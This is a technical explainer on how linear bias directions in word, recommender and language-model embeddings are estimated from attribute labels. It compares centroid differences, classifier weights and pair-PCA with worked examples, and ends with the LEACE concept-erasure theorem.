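# Linear bias directions in learned embeddings: how they are estimated from attribute labels and what they miss

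## What a bias direction is and what it is used for

Many machine-learning systems represent words, people, products and images as embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, learned from data, that gives an item's position in a space with many dimensions, often several hundred. A bias direction is a single vector in this space that researchers take to represent an attribute such as gender or race. They compute it from a limited number of examples labeled with the attribute, for instance as "female" or "male", and then use it to score or edit other embeddings, including those of unlabeled items.

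### How training places similar things together

Two widely used methods, word2vec and GloVe, build word vectors from co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear near each other in text. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability that two words appear together divided by the probability expected if they appeared independently. Training can then be understood as a search for vectors whose inner products (matching coordinates multiplied, then summed) approximate this ratio or its logarithm. "Nurse" and "doctor" both appear near "hospital" and "patient", so their vectors need similar inner products with the vectors of those words and end up close together.

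Recommender systems learn embeddings from user behaviour. A latent factor model gives each user and each item an entity vector, and adjusts these vectors until they predict which users will engage with which items. Two podcasts with much the same audience get similar vectors, even if the system has no information about their content. *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias* (Beattie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a study from Spotify, notes that although a podcast has no gender, its vector can be measurably associated with one. Other systems in the same company may use that vector as an input, which passes the association on to them.

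### A small example

Take six users with embeddings of only two numbers each, and one podcast in the same space.

| Entity | Label | Embedding | First coordinate | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | female | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| User 2 | female | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| User 3 | female | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| User 4 | male | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |
| User 5 | male | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| User 6 | male | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
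| Podcast | none | (3, 4) | 3 | −1 |

Averaging each coordinate over a group gives the group's mean vector, which is (1, 0) for the women and (−1, 0) for the men. Subtracting the men's mean from the women's gives the centroid difference, (2, 0), which points along the first coordinate.

The projection of a vector onto a direction is the component of the vector that lies along it. To find its length, scale the direction to length 1 and take the inner product. For the podcast and the centroid difference the result is 3. Projecting out the direction means subtracting that component, which leaves (0, 4). Cosine similarity also takes the vector's own length into account:

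cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The podcast's vector has length 5, so its cosine with the centroid difference is 3/5, or 0.6. Cosine ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, and is 0 for perpendicular ones.

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts one group if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The points where the total is zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The weights form a vector perpendicular to the boundary, called the classifier direction. A support-vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap between the groups. For these six users, it gives weights proportional to (1, −1) and classifies all six correctly.

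Both methods use the same six labels, but the podcast scores +3 on the centroid difference, which is the female side, and −1 on the classifier's total, which is the male side.

### From word analogies to a gender direction

The idea that a difference between vectors can stand for an attribute comes from work on word analogies. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that "King − Man + Woman" gives a vector very close to "Queen". The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" seemed to apply generally to pairs of male and female words. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), the word2vec paper, aimed to preserve such regularities and provided a larger test set for them.

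Korchinski and colleagues offer an explanation of why this works. Suppose that each word is a list of yes/no attributes (feminine or not, royal or not), and that each attribute independently affects which other words appear near it. "King" and "queen" then differ in one attribute, as do "man" and "woman". For any third word, the ratio between its chances of appearing near "king" and near "queen" equals the ratio for "man" and "woman". Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences, so vectors that reproduce the logarithm of co-occurrence satisfy the analogy exactly. The model also explains an earlier finding that the analogy survives when researchers delete the co-occurrences of all the masculine–feminine pairs from the data, since the rest of the vocabulary has the same pattern. The explanation depends on the attributes acting independently. If gender affects which words appear near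 "grandfather" differently from how it affects those near "king", the two differences no longer match.

Actual embeddings satisfy the assumption only in part. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, contrast a reported accuracy of 75% for GloVe on analogy tests with less than 30% on a larger benchmark. The usual scoring also makes the test easier by excluding the starting word from the possible answers, because that word is often the closest one (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*). Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, judged the test flawed but still found linguistic regularities in several popular embeddings.

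Bolukbasi and colleagues turned the analogy offset into a tool for studying bias. Working mainly with a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding trained on Google News, they subtracted "he" from "she" and projected the names of occupations onto the result. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" extreme, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" extreme. A single pair gives a noisy estimate because words have other uses. For example, "man" can also mean humanity, and "grandfather" is also a verb. They therefore took ten pairs and computed the first principal component of the ten differences, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. This pair-PCA direction explained most of the variance, and far more than any other component. They hypothesised from this that one direction largely captures gender, but allowed that the true subspace could have more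 dimensions.

*Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) named the assumption the linear subspace hypothesis. Opinions on it have differed since. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) reports roughly one important gender direction in a Wikipedia embedding, while *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) cites work from 2020 that finds gender information in hundreds of directions.

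The 2016 paper also introduced two tools that much later work took as its starting point. The direct-bias score measures how far a set N of words that ought to be neutral leans on the gender direction g:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × the sum over all words w in N of |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strict the score is. With c = 1, the score is the average absolute cosine, which was 0.08 for 327 occupations. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. For rough comparison, random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046, although word vectors do not spread evenly in all directions.

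The second tool is the neutralise step. It projects g out of each neutral word and rescales what remains to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

"Nurse" then has a cosine of exactly 0 with g. A companion step, equalise, puts both words in a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" at the same distance from every neutral word. After both steps, crowd-workers judged 6% of the top 150 "she–he" analogies stereotypical, down from 19%.

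Later work has found faults in both of these 2016 tools. In *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) construct a case in which direct bias rates an unbiased word as biased and a biased word as unbiased. One group consists of the vectors (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the other of their opposites, (1, −2) and (1, 2). The groups differ on the horizontal axis, but the differences within the pairs vary most along the vertical axis, so the principal component is vertical. A word at (0, 1) therefore receives the maximum score of 1, although on average it is equally similar to both groups. A word at (1, 0) receives 0, although it is more similar to the second group than to the first. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) chose not to use methods like neutralising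 in their experiments because, they said, such methods leave a word's nearest neighbours unchanged.

### What researchers do with a direction

The oldest use of a bias direction is to score things that have no attribute label. Bolukbasi and colleagues scored occupations, and Beattie and colleagues examined the association between podcast genres and user gender. The scores can also be used to compare two systems. Occupations projected onto "she" minus "he" fall in a similar order in word2vec and GloVe, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Beattie and colleagues compared versions of a Spotify recommender trained with and without user gender as an input, and found significant gender association in both.

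Developers can also use a bias direction to change the vectors, either to remove an attribute from embeddings before another system receives them or to alter a model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, altered the decisions of language models that screened job applicants. They worked on activations, the internal vectors a model computes as it processes text, and distinguish three operations: adding a multiple of the direction, subtracting the projection onto it, and moving the projection to a chosen value, such as the midpoint between the two group means. They chose the midpoint. Differences in interview rates by race or gender, which had reached 12% in realistic settings, typically fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%.

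The kind of embedding limits the choice of method. Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector. In a contextual model such as BERT, a word's vector depends on the sentence around it, and a large language model has activations at every layer. Beattie and colleagues emphasise that entities in recommender systems often have no natural pairs. A particular podcast listener has no counterpart who differs only in gender, as "she" does in "he", so the 2016 method cannot be used without changes.

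### Three senses of "capture"

The statement that a direction captures gender can mean any of the following:

- The direction separates the groups: the projections of labelled examples are enough to tell which group each belongs to.
- It describes how the groups differ: a step along it leads from the typical member of one group to the typical member of the other.
- A system's behaviour depends on it: if someone changes a vector along the direction, the output changes in the corresponding way.

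The six users show that the first two can differ. The classifier direction (1, −1) separates the women from the men perfectly, but as a description it wrongly suggests that women have lower values on the second coordinate, where both groups have the same values. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the general case. Let the first coordinate be a signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and let the second be the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ cancels the disturbance and recovers the signal exactly, so x₂ (a "suppressor" variable) gets a weight of −1 even though it contains no signal.

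The centroid difference, by contrast, correctly describes the average difference between the groups, but no cut-off on the first coordinate classifies more than four of the six users correctly. Work on words also relies on the distinction between separating two groups and describing how they differ. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) assumes only that a hyperplane can separate two sets of words, which is a weaker condition than parallel differences between the paired words.

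Suppose a recommender ranks podcasts by the user's second coordinate alone. Moving a user along the centroid difference changes no recommendations, although the entire average difference between women and men lies along that direction. Moving the user along (1, −1) changes the ranking, but only because it changes the second coordinate, which is unrelated to gender in this example. An edit that changes a system's output therefore doesn't prove that the system was using the attribute.

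Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a property can be separable in a trained network's vectors even if the network does not use it. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using a control dataset in which every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They then trained a probe, a classifier that tries to read a property from the vectors, to recover tense. For one network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on ordinary data of the same size and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings the network started with. The probe was a small non-linear network, but a linear probe's success would not show that a network uses a property either.

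According to Lee and colleagues, whether a feature is linearly readable and whether later computation uses it are "logically distinct" claims. They discuss a 2024 theory that uses a special inner product to unite three properties, namely a shared subspace, linear readability and control by adding a vector. The result applies to the final layer of a language model and to concepts defined by matched word pairs, so it does not justify inferring one property from another for embeddings in general.

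### What "bias" means here

In this literature, "bias" usually means a skewed association. For Bolukbasi and colleagues, a word that should be gender-neutral, such as "nurse", suggests bias if it lies closer to "woman" than to "man". Closeness to "woman" alone is not evidence of bias, because "nurse" is also fairly close to "man". A gendered word such as "brother" is rightly closer to "man", and Schröder and colleagues make the same distinction between "aunt" and "nurse". Somebody has to decide which words should be neutral, and Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that their own list is subjective and should ideally suit the application.

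Beattie and colleagues distinguish between bias, a statistically skewed result that can produce harm; stereotype, a product of biases held in society; and representational harm, which occurs when a system reinforces the subordination of a group. An association between a podcast genre and female listeners may simply reflect who listens to that genre. The association becomes a problem if, for example, a later component groups users into stereotyped clusters and uses those clusters to rank their recommendations.

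Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested how closely bias in an embedding's word associations correlates with bias in applications that use the embedding. They measured the associations with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares average cosines between lists of words, such as male and female terms with career and family terms. Schröder and colleagues prove that a single word's WEAT association is proportional to its cosine with the difference between two group means, so the test is closely related to a bias direction. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues deliberately made embeddings more and less biased, then trained systems on them to detect hate speech or to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, the two kinds of bias correlated moderately well in a few conditions, but in most conditions the correlation was absent or negative.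 They recommend measuring bias in the application itself.

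## How a direction is computed from labels, and why the methods disagree

In the six-user example, the centroid difference and the support-vector machine used the same labels but gave directions 45 degrees apart. The methods disagree because each optimises a different quantity.

μ_A and μ_B are the mean vectors of groups A and B, and δ = μ_A − μ_B is the centroid difference. C is the within-group covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies within a group and how strongly the coordinates vary together. I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and d is the difference between the two vectors in a pair.

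| Method | Direction | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid difference | δ | Two labelled groups |
| Linear discriminant analysis | C⁻¹δ | Two labelled groups with enough examples to estimate and invert C |
| Ridge regression | (C + kI)⁻¹δ | Two labelled groups and a penalty k |
| Logistic regression | The weights that make the labels most probable | Two labelled groups, usually with a penalty |
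| Support-vector machine | The weights of the boundary with the widest margin | Two labelled groups, with a penalty if they overlap |
| Pair-PCA | The leading eigenvector of the average of ddᵀ | Matched pairs |

### Subtracting one mean from the other

The centroid difference is the easiest to compute. It requires no tuning, and the groups can differ in size and don't need to be matched member by member. Swapping the labels reverses the direction, so its sign is only a convention. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, still includes the centroid difference as a baseline alongside several newer methods.

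Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove a sense in which this choice is optimal. Suppose that every vector in group B has a counterpart in group A, and that we want a single vector v that moves each B vector as close as possible to its counterpart. The average squared error splits into two parts:

average of ‖d − v‖² = average of ‖d − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖²

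Here d̄ is the average difference. The choice of v affects only the last term, which is zero when v = d̄. If each vector belongs to one pair, d̄ equals δ however the vectors are matched, because the average of the differences is the difference of the averages. The theorem concerns the average shift and does not show that δ separates the groups well. Im and Li note that the best average shift can be poor for individual examples.

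In a language model, one must also choose which layer to compute the direction from, because each layer has its own activations. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, computed centroid differences for 17 concepts in 29 models and followed each one through the layers around a peak in the separation between the groups. The directions at the start and end of those layers had an average absolute cosine of only 0.285. Estimation error cannot explain this difference, since the corresponding noise floor was 0.970. A centroid difference from one layer may therefore poorly represent the same concept a few layers later.

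### WEAT also relies on one direction

The link between a word's WEAT score and a difference between group means follows directly from the formula. For a word w and two lists of attribute words, such as female terms A and male terms B, its score is

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

Write ŵ, â and b̂ for the vectors scaled to length 1, so that each cosine becomes an inner product. Since ŵ appears in every term, it can be taken outside the averages:

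s(w, A, B) = ŵ · g, where g = average of â over A − average of b̂ over B

The vector g is the mean of the normalised attribute vectors in one list minus the mean of those in the other. The score depends on the two lists only through g, however long they are. Beattie and colleagues use the same formula for users and podcasts, so their entity score also reduces to an inner product with one vector.

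For example, let A contain (3, 4) and (5, 0), and let B contain (0, 2) and (−4, 3). After scaling each vector to unit length, the average of A is (0.8, 0.4) and the average of B is (−0.4, 0.8), so g = (1.2, −0.4). The word (2, 0) scales to (1, 0) and scores 1.2. Averaging its cosines with the words in each set and subtracting gives the same score, 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Without scaling, the centroid difference is (6, −0.5), about 14 degrees away from g. The directions differ because longer vectors have more influence on the unscaled difference, while scaling gives every attribute word the same weight.

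For the full test, researchers subtract the average score of one set of target words, such as family terms, from that of another, such as career terms, and divide by the standard deviation of all the scores. Multiplying g by ten multiplies both the numerator and denominator by ten, so the effect size depends on the direction of g but not its length. The effect size can therefore be large even if the female and male lists have almost the same average vector.

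The identity also implies that a word perpendicular to g scores zero, even if its other components are informative about gender. Schröder and colleagues warn that WEAT can confirm a particular stereotype but cannot prove that an embedding has none.

### Training a classifier

Let the label t be +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and let f(x) = w · x + b be the classifier's total for a vector x. The common linear methods differ in how they penalise errors:

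- A support-vector machine with a hard margin minimises ‖w‖² subject to t f(x) ≥ 1 for every example. The gap between the groups is 2/‖w‖, so the shortest permitted w gives the widest gap. If the groups overlap, no w meets the condition. A soft-margin machine instead minimises the average of max(0, 1 − t f(x)) plus a penalty λ‖w‖².
- Logistic regression turns f(x) into a probability and minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−t f(x))), usually with the same kind of penalty.
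- Ridge regression treats the label as a number to predict and minimises the average of (t − f(x))² plus λ‖w‖².
- Linear discriminant analysis models each group as a normal (bell-shaped) cloud with the same covariance, and computes C⁻¹δ directly.

None of these objectives asks w to point from one mean to the other.

### Why the weights turn away from the centroid difference

Suppose two equally large, normally distributed groups have means that differ by (2, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so a member with a high first coordinate usually has a high second one too.

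The group means are 2 apart along the centroid difference, and each group has a standard deviation of 1 in that direction. A cut-off halfway between the means is one standard deviation from each and classifies about 84% of examples correctly.

The second coordinate has the same distribution in both groups, so it cannot separate them on its own, but it predicts much of the variation in the first. An example that is one unit above average on the second coordinate is, on average, 0.8 above its group's mean on the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first removes this part of the variation. The means remain 2 apart, but the variance within each group falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the standard deviation to 0.6. The halfway cut-off is now 1.67 standard deviations from each mean, and accuracy rises to about 95%.

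The weights for this improved score are (1, −0.8), a direction about 39 degrees from the centroid difference. The general formula gives the same result:

C⁻¹δ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1] × (2, 0) = (5.56, −4.44), which is proportional to (1, −0.8)

The semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. To see where the formula comes from, consider any direction w. The projected means are w · δ apart, and the variance within each group is wᵀCw. The best direction maximises the squared gap relative to that variance:

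(w · δ)² / (wᵀCw)

The maximum is at w = C⁻¹δ, or any multiple of it. Multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces the weight on noisy directions and uses correlated coordinates to cancel each other's noise. The result points the same way as δ only if δ lies along a principal axis of the within-group cloud, which is true of every δ when the cloud is perfectly round.

As with the podcast, the choice of method changes the scores of unlabelled items. Measured from the midpoint between the groups, an item at (0, 1) scores 0 on the centroid difference but −0.8 on the discriminant.

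Ridge regression gives a direction between the discriminant and the centroid difference, depending on the penalty. In the example, the weights are proportional to (1 + k, −0.8), where k increases with the penalty. With no penalty, they match the discriminant. They are 22 degrees from the centroid difference when k = 1, and less than 5 degrees from it when k = 9. Two teams that report "the ridge direction" can therefore have quite different vectors if they chose different penalties.

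Logistic regression gives the same direction as the discriminant if the groups are normally distributed with equal covariance and there are enough examples. The direction also depends on how long the regression trains. Im and Li show that the first training step from weights near zero points almost along the centroid difference, and that later steps can move the direction far from it, especially with few examples.

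Changing the scale of a coordinate can also separate the two directions. Suppose δ = (1, 1) and C is the identity matrix, so the centroid difference and the discriminant coincide. Multiplying the first coordinate of every vector by ten changes the centroid difference to (10, 1) but the discriminant to (0.1, 1), because the weight on that coordinate must shrink tenfold to compensate. The discriminant still makes the same predictions, but the two directions are now 79 degrees apart. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) prove the same inverse scaling for unpenalised logistic regression in *Navigating Neural Space* and note that researchers commonly skip the normalisation that would avoid it.

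Suppressor variables cause the same difficulty in brain imaging. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that researchers cannot read raw classifier weights directly as maps of brain activity. A 2014 method by Stefan Haufe and colleagues converts the weights into an "activation pattern". *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes* gives the formula, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data and then rescales the result. In the two-dimensional example, C times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points along the centroid difference. Using the covariance of the pooled data instead of C changes only the vector's length.

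### How a support-vector machine departs from the rule

A support-vector machine's weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples, computed without means or covariances. Only the support vectors, which are the examples on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary, can contribute to the sum. Every other example could move further from the boundary without changing the direction.

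Adding a seventh user, a woman at (5, −8), moves the women's mean from (1, 0) to (2, −2) and turns the centroid difference from (2, 0) to (3, −2), a change of 34 degrees. The new user lies far on the female side of the old boundary, so the support-vector machine still gives weights proportional to (1, −1). Most typical members of a large group have no effect on its direction either, so the direction depends on a few examples near the boundary. Pahde and colleagues found in two-dimensional simulations that this direction varied with the random sample when the groups overlapped.

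When the groups are normally distributed and the sample is large, a support-vector machine still tends to find a direction with low within-group variance. Pahde and colleagues prove a version of this for hard margins: among directions with the same projected means, one with less variance and a weight vector at least as long has a wider expected margin once the sample is large enough. With a soft margin and a very strong penalty on the weights, every example falls inside the margin. All examples then have equal influence, and if the groups are the same size, the weight vector points along the difference between their centroids. The support-vector direction therefore varies with the strength of the penalty, as the ridge direction does.

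*Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) analyses data piling, in which all members of a group have exactly the same projection onto some direction. This happens with the six users, where the first coordinate minus the second is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. With 20 labelled words in 300 dimensions, some direction will almost always produce such piles, even if the labels are random. Perfect separation of the training words is therefore no evidence of a gender direction, and researchers need to test the classifier on examples it did not train on.

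The discriminant formula also fails here. In 300 dimensions, 20 examples in two groups can reveal variation in at most 18 independent directions, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. Adding a ridge penalty makes it invertible, but the penalty also helps determine the direction.

### Principal components of matched pairs

In the version that follows the 2016 method, the pair-PCA direction is the unit vector u for which the average of (u · d)² is largest. Equivalently, it is the leading eigenvector of the matrix

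M = average of ddᵀ = Cov(d) + d̄d̄ᵀ

The first part, Cov(d), measures how the differences vary from pair to pair. The second comes from their average, which is the centroid difference of the paired vectors. The pair-PCA direction is close to the centroid difference only if the second part dominates.

Standard PCA centres the differences by subtracting their average, which leaves only Cov(d) and discards the shift that researchers want to find. The direction should be easiest to find when every pair has exactly the same difference, but Im and Li point out that centred PCA then has no variation to analyse and gives no direction.

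Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both of its words, then applying PCA to all the resulting vectors, as *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* explains. A pair with difference d contributes +d/2 and −d/2, which average to zero, so centring removes nothing. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) get the same direction by stacking the differences in a matrix and taking its top singular vector, without centring.

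Other work uses both conventions, under names that can mislead. *EasySteer* (2025), a toolkit for steering language models, offers "Center PCA", which subtracts midpoints and so keeps the shift. It also offers "Diff PCA", which applies PCA to the raw differences and loses the shift if the software centres its input. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) gives each difference a random sign before PCA. The signed differences then average to roughly zero, so centring barely changes them.

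*Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi* (Kirtane and Anand, 2022) uses both the midpoint and raw-difference versions. One of its measures ranks neutral words by similarity to the average masculine word and again by similarity to the average feminine word, then correlates the two rankings. For Hindi words about anger, the correlation was 57.2% with neither direction removed, 94.5% with the midpoint direction removed, and 38.1% with the raw-difference direction removed. On a second measure, based on distances, the raw-difference version did better. Without centring, the two calculations would give identical directions, so centring is a likely reason for the gap.

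### Why random pairs fail

When entities have no natural pairs, matching members of the two groups at random adds each group's internal variation to the differences. If a and b are independent draws from groups with the same covariance C, then d = a − b has mean δ and covariance 2C. Centred PCA returns the leading eigenvector of 2C, which is the direction of greatest variation within the groups and does not depend on δ. Without centring, the matrix is 2C + δδᵀ, and the doubled within-group variance can still outweigh the shift δ in determining the leading eigenvector.

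Suppose the shift is again (2, 0), but the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 9. The differences between random pairs then have variances 2 and 18. Without centring, the shift adds 2² = 4 to the first value, giving 6 and 18. The second value is still larger, so the pair-PCA direction is perpendicular to the centroid difference. Using more random pairs would only estimate this wrong direction more precisely. The uncentred method would recover the direction of the shift only if the group means were more than 4 apart.

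Now suppose the pairs are well matched, with a correlation of 0.9 between partners on each coordinate. Most of the within-group variation cancels, and the differences have variances of 0.2 and 1.8. Adding the squared shift to the first gives 4.2 and 1.8, so the uncentred method now finds the right direction.

| Pairs | Variances after centring | Centred direction | Average squares without centring | Uncentred direction |
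|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 and 18 | (0, 1) | 6 and 18 | (0, 1) |
| Well matched | 0.2 and 1.8 | (0, 1) | 4.2 and 1.8 | (1, 0) |

With these variances, the uncentred method succeeds only if the correlation between partners exceeds 0.75. Centred PCA fails in both cases. Averaging the differences gives (2, 0) in both, apart from sampling error. Applying PCA to the pooled vectors, without pairs, also fails because it returns the second coordinate, which has variance 9 compared with 2 for the first.

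A dominant first component is weak evidence that PCA has found the attribute. In the random-pair example, the first component accounts for 75% of the total (18 out of 24) but is unrelated to the group difference. Dev and Phillips randomly paired ten common male names with ten female ones and found that the relative sizes of the components resembled those for true gendered pairs, but this does not establish that the leading directions matched. They considered random pairing imprecise and instead used the difference between the average female and male names. Its inner product with the word-pair direction was 0.809, an angle of about 36 degrees.

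Pair-PCA clearly failed when Beattie and colleagues used randomly matched users. The cosine between the pair-PCA direction and the centroid difference was only 0.03 or 0.06, depending on whether the recommender was trained with gender. They advise using pair-PCA only with pairs that reliably isolate the attribute.

Good pairs do not fix the centred version, and an experiment with a language model is consistent with this. Im and Li used pairs in which the same multiple-choice question had different answers, and added the resulting directions to the activations of Llama-7B-Chat. Across seven behaviours, the model chose the target answer 62–90% of the time with the mean difference, 32–68% with PCA of the differences and 36–82% with a classifier direction. The mean difference did best on every behaviour. In a plot for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the positive and negative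 examples differed along an axis almost perpendicular to the PCA direction.

However, the scores do not isolate the effect of direction, because the vectors also differed in length. The PCA vectors had length 1, while the mean differences kept their natural length. The researchers tried multipliers only up to 3, so some of the PCA results may reflect steps that were too short.

### Testing the methods against known directions

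Nobody knows the true direction for gender in advance. Pahde and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting visual features into images and comparing a network's activations for the same image with and without the feature. They used the difference between the two activation vectors as the true direction for that image.

They used three controlled datasets:

- They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of 25,331 skin photographs.
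- They increased the brightness of 20% of the images from one age group in a collection of 12,611 hand X-rays.
- They generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as a yellow beak of a particular shape. To remove the feature, they replaced that part with a random alternative.

They then compared classifier weights, which they call filters, with patterns. A filter predicts the label from the activations. A pattern reverses the regression and predicts each activation from the label:

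pattern = Cov(activation, label) / Var(label)

For labels 0 and 1, this equals the centroid difference. The researchers measured alignment as the average cosine similarity with the true directions. They measured separability as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random image with the feature scores higher than a random image without it.

In VGG16, an image-recognition network, the pattern aligned significantly better than the support-vector weights at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets, but the support-vector weights separated the groups better. Two other networks, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, showed the same trend, as did lasso, ridge and logistic weights. Rescaling the activations improved the alignment of the classifier weights, but they still aligned less well than the pattern.

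This is the trade-off that the formula C⁻¹δ predicts. Pahde and colleagues also derive it for two-dimensional noise with a variable orientation. If τ is the angle of the correlated noise and σ² the variance of the remaining noise, the direction with the least variance gives the second coordinate a weight of

−(sin τ cos τ) / (σ² + cos² τ)

relative to a weight of 1 on the first. At 45 degrees with σ² = 1/8, the result is −0.8, as in the example above. The true direction stays at (1, 0) throughout.

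The better alignment also affected conclusions about what the networks used. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures the fraction of images in which a small step along the direction would raise the score for a class. A result near 0.5 suggests that the feature does not matter. Each bird class had only one valid feature, so the correct result was far from 0.5. The pattern gave the most extreme possible result for all three networks. The classifier directions did so only for ResNet18, and understated how much the other two networks depended on the feature.

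In another experiment, the researchers retrained networks with a penalty for sensitivity to the inserted feature, then tested them on images that all contained it. For VGG16 on skin images, accuracy was 28% before correction, 36% with the support-vector direction and 69% with the pattern. On X-rays, the figures were 50%, 70% and 75%. The pattern did worse in some cases with ResNet18. On X-rays, accuracy was 67% with the pattern and 74% with logistic regression, and on skin images, the pattern reduced accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%. The methods gave similar accuracy when the feature was a real sticking plaster in skin photographs rather than an inserted one.

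Calling the pattern the true direction rests on an assumption. Each activation must be the sum of a signal that depends on the label and other variation whose average does not. In symbols, if p is the true direction and D is everything else, then

δ = p + (average of D in group A − average of D in group B)

The bracket is zero only if everything else is balanced between the groups. Inserting a feature into randomly chosen images achieves this balance, at least among images of the same class, but grouping users by labels such as "female" and "male" does not. If the women in a sample are younger than the men, or more of them live in cities, the centroid difference includes age and city life as well as gender. Collecting more users of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not remove these other attributes from it. Pahde and colleagues suggest correlated signals as a possible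 reason for the poorer ResNet18 result on X-rays.

The measure of alignment also favors the centroid difference, because a vector scores higher the more closely it points along the average change, which is what the centroid difference estimates. The experiments are therefore good evidence that classifier weights can misdescribe a known change, but they do not show that centroid differences isolate social attributes.

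Pahde and colleagues recommend the pattern for testing or correcting a network's sensitivity to a feature. They suggest that classifier weights may be better for detecting whether a feature is present, because detection depends more on a precise boundary than on an accurate description. One example is a concept bottleneck model, which scores each input on a set of named concepts and passes the scores to a final classifier. The final classifier can compensate for weights that point away from the true change, as long as the scores still separate the examples.

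## What removing one direction guarantees

The methods described so far differ on which direction best represents an attribute, but for concept erasure, a theorem determines which direction to remove in some cases. Concept erasure means changing embeddings so that a given class of probes can no longer predict an attribute from them. If the probes are linear and the attribute has two groups, removing the centroid difference is necessary and sufficient.

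*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves the result for any number of groups. Its standard is linear guardedness, which means that no linear probe predicts the attribute with a lower average loss than the best constant guess, the same for every example. The loss can be any convex function of the probe's output, meaning that the average loss over several outputs is never below the loss at their average. Convex losses include those used to train logistic regression, ridge regression and support-vector machines.

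### The equal-means theorem

A set of embeddings linearly guards an attribute exactly when all of the attribute's groups have the same mean vector. Four steps show that equal means are enough:

1. Take any linear probe f(x) = w · x + b. Within one group, its average loss is at least the loss at its average output, because the loss is convex (Jensen's inequality).
2. Since f is linear, its average output over a group is its output at the group's mean, w · μ + b.
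3. If every group has the same mean, this output is the same number for every group.
4. The probe's loss is therefore at least the loss of always answering with that number. That is a constant guess, so the probe cannot beat the best constant guess.

For the converse, it is enough to find one convex loss for which unequal means let a probe do better. Belrose and colleagues use the logistic loss, and with two groups the argument is short. Let p be the fraction of examples in group A, and let t be 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The best constant guess gives everyone a probability of p. At that point, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the average of (p − t)x, which is

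p(1 − p)μ_B − p(1 − p)μ_A = −p(1 − p)δ

Unless the centroid difference δ is zero, moving the weights slightly along δ lowers the loss, so some linear probe beats the constant guess. The loss gradient at the constant guess lies along δ, which is also why logistic regression starts out in that direction, as Im and Li found.

The group means are equal exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with the label. They are also equal exactly when every linear score has the same average in each group, which is a form of the fairness criterion called statistical parity.

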